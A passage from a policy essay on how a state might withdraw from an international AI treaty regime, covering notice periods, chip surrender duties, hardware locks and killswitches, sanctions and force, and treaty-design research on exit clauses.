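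China objects to the whole approach. Its foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by repeating that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The article adds that cutting China out would raise everyone's costs and that American export controls have helped China's chipmakers grow.

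The point about costs has some force. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Qi and Yin cite, with high-speed memory scarce and expensive, Apple has been testing memory chips from two Chinese companies even though the Trump administration does not want it to buy them. But China has also brought politics into supply chains by restricting minerals and Nexperia's chips to put pressure on other governments.

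For an AI regime, the more important objection may be that these groups are competing for members, so a state that leaves one could join another. If the United States and China both joined a single regime, Washington would have to enforce the rules with China, which Pax Silica was meant to exclude.

### Could the regime survive without its main supplier?

If the United States left, the other members would have to decide whether the regime was still worth keeping. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) used data on 532 international organisations from 1909 onwards to estimate whether a member's exit changed the risk that an organisation would die.

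On average, exits made no clear difference to whether an organisation survived, even when several states left. Most organisations can manage without any one member, and the remaining states sometimes cooperate better once a dissatisfied member has gone. The exit of a founding member, however, raised the risk that the organisation would die, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute to a loss of leadership and legitimacy. Organisations were more likely to survive when an economically powerful member left. The case studies suggest this is because some organisations reformed to win the powerful state back, while in others the remaining members became more united once it was no longer putting pressure on them.

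The United States would almost certainly be a founder of an AI regime and its richest member, so the two findings support opposite conclusions. Whether the regime could continue without the United States probably depends on what the regime does. Testing models, sharing incident reports and setting standards could continue, if less effectively, and might last until a later American government wanted to return.

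If the United States left, control of the chip supply could not continue in the same way. The remaining members would lose the designers of the best chips and the export rules that bind foreign factories, and no reform would replace either. A closer match is the African and Malagasy Coffee Organization, which, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, collapsed in 2007 after its leading states left. A group of coffee producers has little to offer without its main producers, and a chip regime without the United States would have a similar problem.

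The study's definition of death may also be too narrow for this purpose. An organisation counts as dead only if it falls below three members, goes ten years without a full meeting or closes its headquarters. An AI regime that kept holding meetings could therefore count as alive for decades after it lost the power to deny anyone chips.

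## Can a regime be designed to make leaving expensive without putting states off joining?

Negotiators could make leaving more damaging for a state by writing duties for departing members into the treaty, or by arranging in advance for the other members to be able to act without that state's help. A government that has decided to leave may ignore the duties. Either approach could also deter states from joining.

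### Asking a leaver to give up its chips

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the exit terms in their draft agreement go beyond those they found in earlier treaties. Article XV uses the "extraordinary events" wording of older arms treaties but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI. It must move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, and its advanced chipmaking equipment, to a site abroad approved by the Executive Council, or permanently disable them.

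A country with 1,000 H100s would give up hardware worth about $31 million at 2025 prices. The United States, which has around 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, would have to give up its best chip factories and chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

A government that left because inspections were a nuisance might comply to avoid trouble. But one that left to train a forbidden model would need those chips, and inspectors can't remove a data centre guarded by the country's army.

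In 2022, Western sanctions ended the leases on more than 400 foreign-owned airliners in Russia, worth roughly $10 billion. Legal ownership did little for the leasing companies once the planes were in Russia, which let its airlines re-register most of them and keep flying them. Western governments had meanwhile frozen about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which they could do because Russia kept that money abroad.

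Article XV would still have a legal use. A state remains bound during its notice period, so refusing to surrender the chips would be a breach. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) explains that withdrawing does not excuse a state from earlier violations. The breach would therefore give other members a legal ground for punishing the state, which a lawful exit would not. The refusal would also show them early that the state probably meant to use the chips.

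Some treaties impose duties that continue after a state leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after withdrawal, according to Huikuri (2023). An AI regime could likewise give inspectors continued access to any chips a state bought while it was a member. That duty would be harder to enforce, because investors can take a government to arbitration and pursue its property abroad, while inspectors have no comparable way to get into a closed data centre.

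Drafters could also block withdrawal at suspicious moments. Under the Geneva Conventions, a state at war cannot leave until there is peace, and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a similar rule. An AI regime could delay any exit while inspectors were investigating the state. The IAEA was investigating North Korea when the country first announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a delay would not stop a government from expelling the inspectors.

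### Locks, killswitches and foreign data centres

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger devices that their draft does not include. All three would have to be in place long before any state wanted to leave.

The first is a hardware lock. Every new AI chip would need regular approval from several parties to keep working, and if a state left, the others would stop approving its chips. If each approval lasted 30 days, all of the leaver's locked chips would stop working within a month. Without locks, about four-fifths of its chips would still work after two years if 10% failed each year.

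The members would have to decide how many approvals a chip needs to keep running. Suppose five parties must all approve a yearly renewal, and each has a 5% chance of refusing for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute. If those chances are independent, a member that follows the rules would have a 23% chance of losing the use of its chips in any year. If three approvals were enough, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. But if a state that left was one of the five, it could then keep its chips running with the approval of two other parties, unless it lost its vote on leaving.

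Governments would also have to trust that the lock contained no hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie recall long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the lock together and justify each choice. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would shut down if the two gave conflicting results. They think even a rise in security costs from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost would be tolerable.

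There are at least three ways to defeat a lock:

- *Opening the chip.* A leaver would have the chips in its own buildings and could take its time. Chips can be built to disable themselves when someone tampers with them, but Aarne and Petrie regard physical protection as a less established science than cryptography.
- *Corrupting production.* Aarne and Petrie suggest closely testing one finished device in 1,000. If a state slipped 1,000 faulty chips into production, that would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. Since 1,000 H100s could pass the draft's training limit in about a month, a 37% chance of missing them is uncomfortably high. Testing three in 1,000 would raise the chance of detection to 95%. Giving each customer a random selection of chips would also help, because the saboteur could not be sure of receiving the faulty ones.
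- *Using old chips.* China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they could all work together, they could repeat the largest known training run in about eight days. A lock on new chips would do nothing about these.

The old chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's total, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. Members would have to find the old chips and put them under supervision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give them 120 days to move all large clusters into declared sites. This would make it easier to fit controls to the chips and to find them if a member later left.

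The second device is a mutual killswitch, which would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. It would cover old chips as well as new ones and threaten the AI services that businesses in a state that left use every day. It would also be frightening to live with, because a false alarm, a hacker or a government that wanted to strike first in a crisis could destroy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of hardware. A state planning to leave would try to remove the switches first, so inspectors would need to check them often.

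The third is to put important data centres in other countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the regime. Before leaving, the owner could copy its models home and keep enough chips there for the training run it planned. The host would also have to be willing to act. Belgium holds most of the frozen Russian reserves, and in 2025 it resisted an EU plan to lend the money to Ukraine, partly because it feared having to repay the money itself. A small country hosting American or Chinese data centres might be just as nervous. Scher and colleagues expect that some armies and intelligence agencies won't even want inspectors in their data centres, so they would be very unlikely to move those centres abroad.

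Inspectors could also take the much simpler step of allowing only slow cables between a data centre's chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, so the data centre could run existing models but could not train a large new one. A state that left the regime could install faster cables, probably within weeks or months. That makes slow cables only a modest obstacle, but governments might accept them more readily than a foreign killswitch.

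### Sanctions and force after exit

Under Article XV, a state remains subject to Article XII after it leaves. Article XII applies to any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if members have credible evidence that it is building superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member that does so must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against it, and the Executive Council reviews the action.

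Leaving would not by itself trigger any of this. A former member would be safe, at least on paper, if it built nothing dangerous, and even a current member would not be safe if it cheated. Most of the threat is therefore a penalty for building superintelligence, whether or not the state has left.

Leaving could still increase the danger. A member that others suspect has five days to explain itself under the dispute procedure, and it can invite inspectors in. A state that has left would find it harder to prove its innocence. The United States and China would also lose the power to block inspections of their own sites. Each would have that power as a member because inspections of suspected sites need a consensus of the Executive Council.

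Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for Article XII. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States joined in, partly to disable the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran was still a party to the NPT, which has no clause authorising force. Two of their other examples are Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which was also an NPT party. North Korea, the only state to have announced its departure from the treaty, has suffered sanctions, but nobody has bombed its nuclear sites.

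Governments seem to use force when they fear a weapon and think they can attack without serious consequences, whether or not a treaty allows it. A weak state would therefore be in danger with or without Article XII. A nuclear-armed state would have little to fear from the article, because bombing data centres in the United States or China could start a nuclear war. A state that left could also copy its trained models to several places before an attack, though it would still lose the large clusters it needed to train new ones.

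The legal basis for attacking a former member is also doubtful. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, but lawyers disagree about how far that covers a future danger. The other members cannot settle the question by treaty, because the treaty would not bind a state that no longer consents to it. In practice, the members' promise not to punish one another for an attack may matter more than whether the attack is legal.

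Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes deliberately leave punishment out of a treaty, though they all understand it could still happen, and gives the NPT as a striking example. Scher and colleagues prefer to write punishment into the treaty, because they think a clear threat deters better and a written clause can limit how members punish.

### How long should the notice period be?

AI can change a great deal while a state waits to leave. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. The best public models could handle tasks of up to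 27 hours on a new, harder set, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The growth over a notice period is then:

> growth = 2^(months of notice ÷ 3.6)

| Notice period | Where it appears | Growth in task length | Starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | NPT | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 2.2-fold | 58 hours |
| 6 months | ABM Treaty | 3.2-fold | 86 hours |
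| 12 months | Draft by Scher and colleagues | 10-fold | 270 hours |

These figures assume that the trend continues, which it might not under a regime designed to slow AI down. If every state obeyed a freeze, a member required to give a year's notice would have to wait a year to leave, but no other state would get ahead of it in that time. If a state outside the regime kept developing AI, though, its AI might improve tenfold before a member that wanted to keep up could leave.

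Finke recommends four months with this situation in mind. In his scenario, an outsider once far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the treaty before the outsider catches up. Developers plan to build the next gigawatt-scale data centres in 12 months at the fastest, but the quickest construction of any frontier data centre so far took about four, so Finke uses the shorter time. Members could accept a longer period if they could reliably see such projects coming or stop them.

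Scher and colleagues propose a longer notice period, 12 months, so that inspectors can remove a departing state's chips before it leaves. They also expect the coalition to stop outsiders from catching up. If it couldn't, a 12-month wait might tempt a worried member to leave without notice. Helfer warns that harsh limits on exit can lead to widespread violations when obeying a treaty becomes unexpectedly burdensome. A treaty could perhaps require 12 months' notice but release members sooner if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was close to the limit.

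A long withdrawal period can outlast the government that wanted to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would quit the Paris Agreement, which barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. The exit took effect in November 2020, and his successor brought the country back 107 days later. But Trump had said in his announcement that the United States would stop implementing the agreement immediately. A government could also stop complying with an AI regime before its withdrawal took effect, unless inspectors or locks prevented it.

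### Leaving out the withdrawal clause

Finke would omit a withdrawal clause if no outsider has a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and the disputes over how states used the exit clauses of the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

The naval treaty supports this only weakly, because it had an exit clause. A state could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, but the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, just in time to end it on that date. By then, Japanese designers had spent about two years on battleships almost twice the permitted size.

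States have also left agreements that had no exit clause. Helfer mentions Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies, which left the World Health Organization around 1950. All of them came back within several years and accepted the fiction that they had only paused their participation. A temporary exit from an AI regime would be more worrying than one from a health organization, because a state could train a great many models in a few years.

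Finke's recommended treaty would give members another way to leave. It would last five years, while a new organisation worked out when members could safely relax the limits. If members could not agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member that wanted to leave in the fourth year could therefore wait and refuse to extend, without facing the consequences of withdrawing. Finke also warns that companies might use the treaty's last months to prepare for a burst of development. An agreement of unlimited duration, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would avoid this problem but require a much bigger commitment from states.

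### Would states still sign?

According to Helfer, states are more willing to ratify a treaty with an exit clause, and may accept deeper commitments in it, because they can leave if things go badly. But if leaving is too easy, members will leave whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient, and the others will hesitate to invest in cooperation that may not last.

One compromise is to require long notice before withdrawal. A state keeps its right to leave and gets some protection against others leaving suddenly. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found that among 86 agreements, those whose members had stronger incentives to cheat tended to require longer notice.

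In an example with invented numbers, a government gives membership an 80% chance of going well, which would mean a gain of 20, and a 20% chance of going badly, in which case staying would mean a loss of 100.

| Exit terms | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Expected value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exit | 20 | Leaves, 0 | 16 |
| Penalty of 50 for leaving | 20 | Leaves, −50 | 6 |
| Penalty of 90 for leaving | 20 | Leaves, −90 | −2 |
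| Penalty of 150 for leaving | 20 | Stays, −100 | −4 |
| Reward of 50 for staying | 70 | Leaves, 0 | 56 |

Only the penalty of 150 keeps the state in when membership goes badly, and with that penalty it would not have joined. But strict terms also bind other members, a benefit the table leaves out. If a penalty of 90 also made a rival less likely to leave, and the state valued that at 10, joining would be worth 8 and the state would sign.

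Environmental treaties give some idea of how governments respond to notice periods in practice. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) studied 619 of them in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds that a state would sign were about ten times higher for treaties requiring more than 12 months' notice of withdrawal than for those requiring exactly 12. States were less likely to sign treaties with notice periods shorter than 12 months. That seems to favour 12 months over Finke's four, but the evidence is limited. Only about 2% of the treaties required more than 12 months, and in the previous decade such treaties attracted fewer signatures.

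Peacock and colleagues also found that states preferred notice periods they knew from treaties they had already signed. Twelve months is the most common period in environmental agreements, so it would at least be familiar. But tough enforcement did put states off, and the odds of signing were about 85% lower for treaties that allowed sanctions for non-compliance or the revocation of the treaty. Article XII goes much further than that, though governments that truly feared superintelligence might see it as protection.

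Some states would object to strict exit terms more than others. In *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, Meyer (2010) argues that a state which expects to grow stronger gives up more by committing itself, because it could get a better deal later. Before joining, it will often want either easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. If China expected to close the gap in chips within ten years, it might therefore resist Article XV more than the United States would. It might also ask for access to American chips in return, which would leave it stronger if it later withdrew.

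*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) models economic agreements and finds that the possibility that a state will leave makes it best to cooperate less from the start, but that eliminating this possibility is never best. One departure from an economic agreement is rarely a disaster. The balance would be different for an AI regime if a single state that left could build something that killed everyone.

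Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that never joined would face much the same chip ban and threat of force as one that left, so harsh exit terms would do little to discourage a small country from joining.

This reasoning does not apply to the first two members. When the United States and China negotiate, no coalition exists yet to punish either of them for refusing. Each would compare the draft treaty with facing no restrictions at all, and signing would mean promising to dismantle most of its AI industry if it later withdrew. The exit terms are therefore most likely to put off the two countries the agreement cannot do without.

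### Stockpiling, deposits and rewards

To limit stockpiling before an exit, suppliers could refuse to sell any member more chips than it could show it was using. But chips in use can also serve as a stockpile, because a data centre that runs chatbots for a national health service can switch to training a forbidden model if its cables are fast enough. Inspectors would have to check a member's total computing power, as well as whether it was in use.

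A regime could also collect a deposit from each state when it joins and keep the money if the state leaves. Huysmans and Crombez mention the payment of a penalty as one possible condition of exit, but a state that refused to give up its chips would probably refuse to pay a fine too. A neutral bank would have to hold the deposit outside the state's reach. A deposit of $100 million might be enough to deter a poor country from leaving, but it might also be more than the country could pay. The deposit would have to be enormous to deter the United States.

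Rewards for staying avoid much of this problem, because a state does not have to risk anything to receive them. In the table above, a reward of 50 creates the same gap between staying and leaving as a penalty of 50, but the reward raises the value of joining from 16 to 56, while the penalty lowers it to 6. Someone has to pay for the reward, and it would still not keep the state in if membership went badly.

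A reward for staying in works best if the other members can stop it at once, as they could with computing they provide from their own data centres. The United States and China have less need of such services, and the most valuable reward each could offer the other is its own restraint. Neither can offer more restraint to keep the other in, but either can end its restraint on the day the other leaves.
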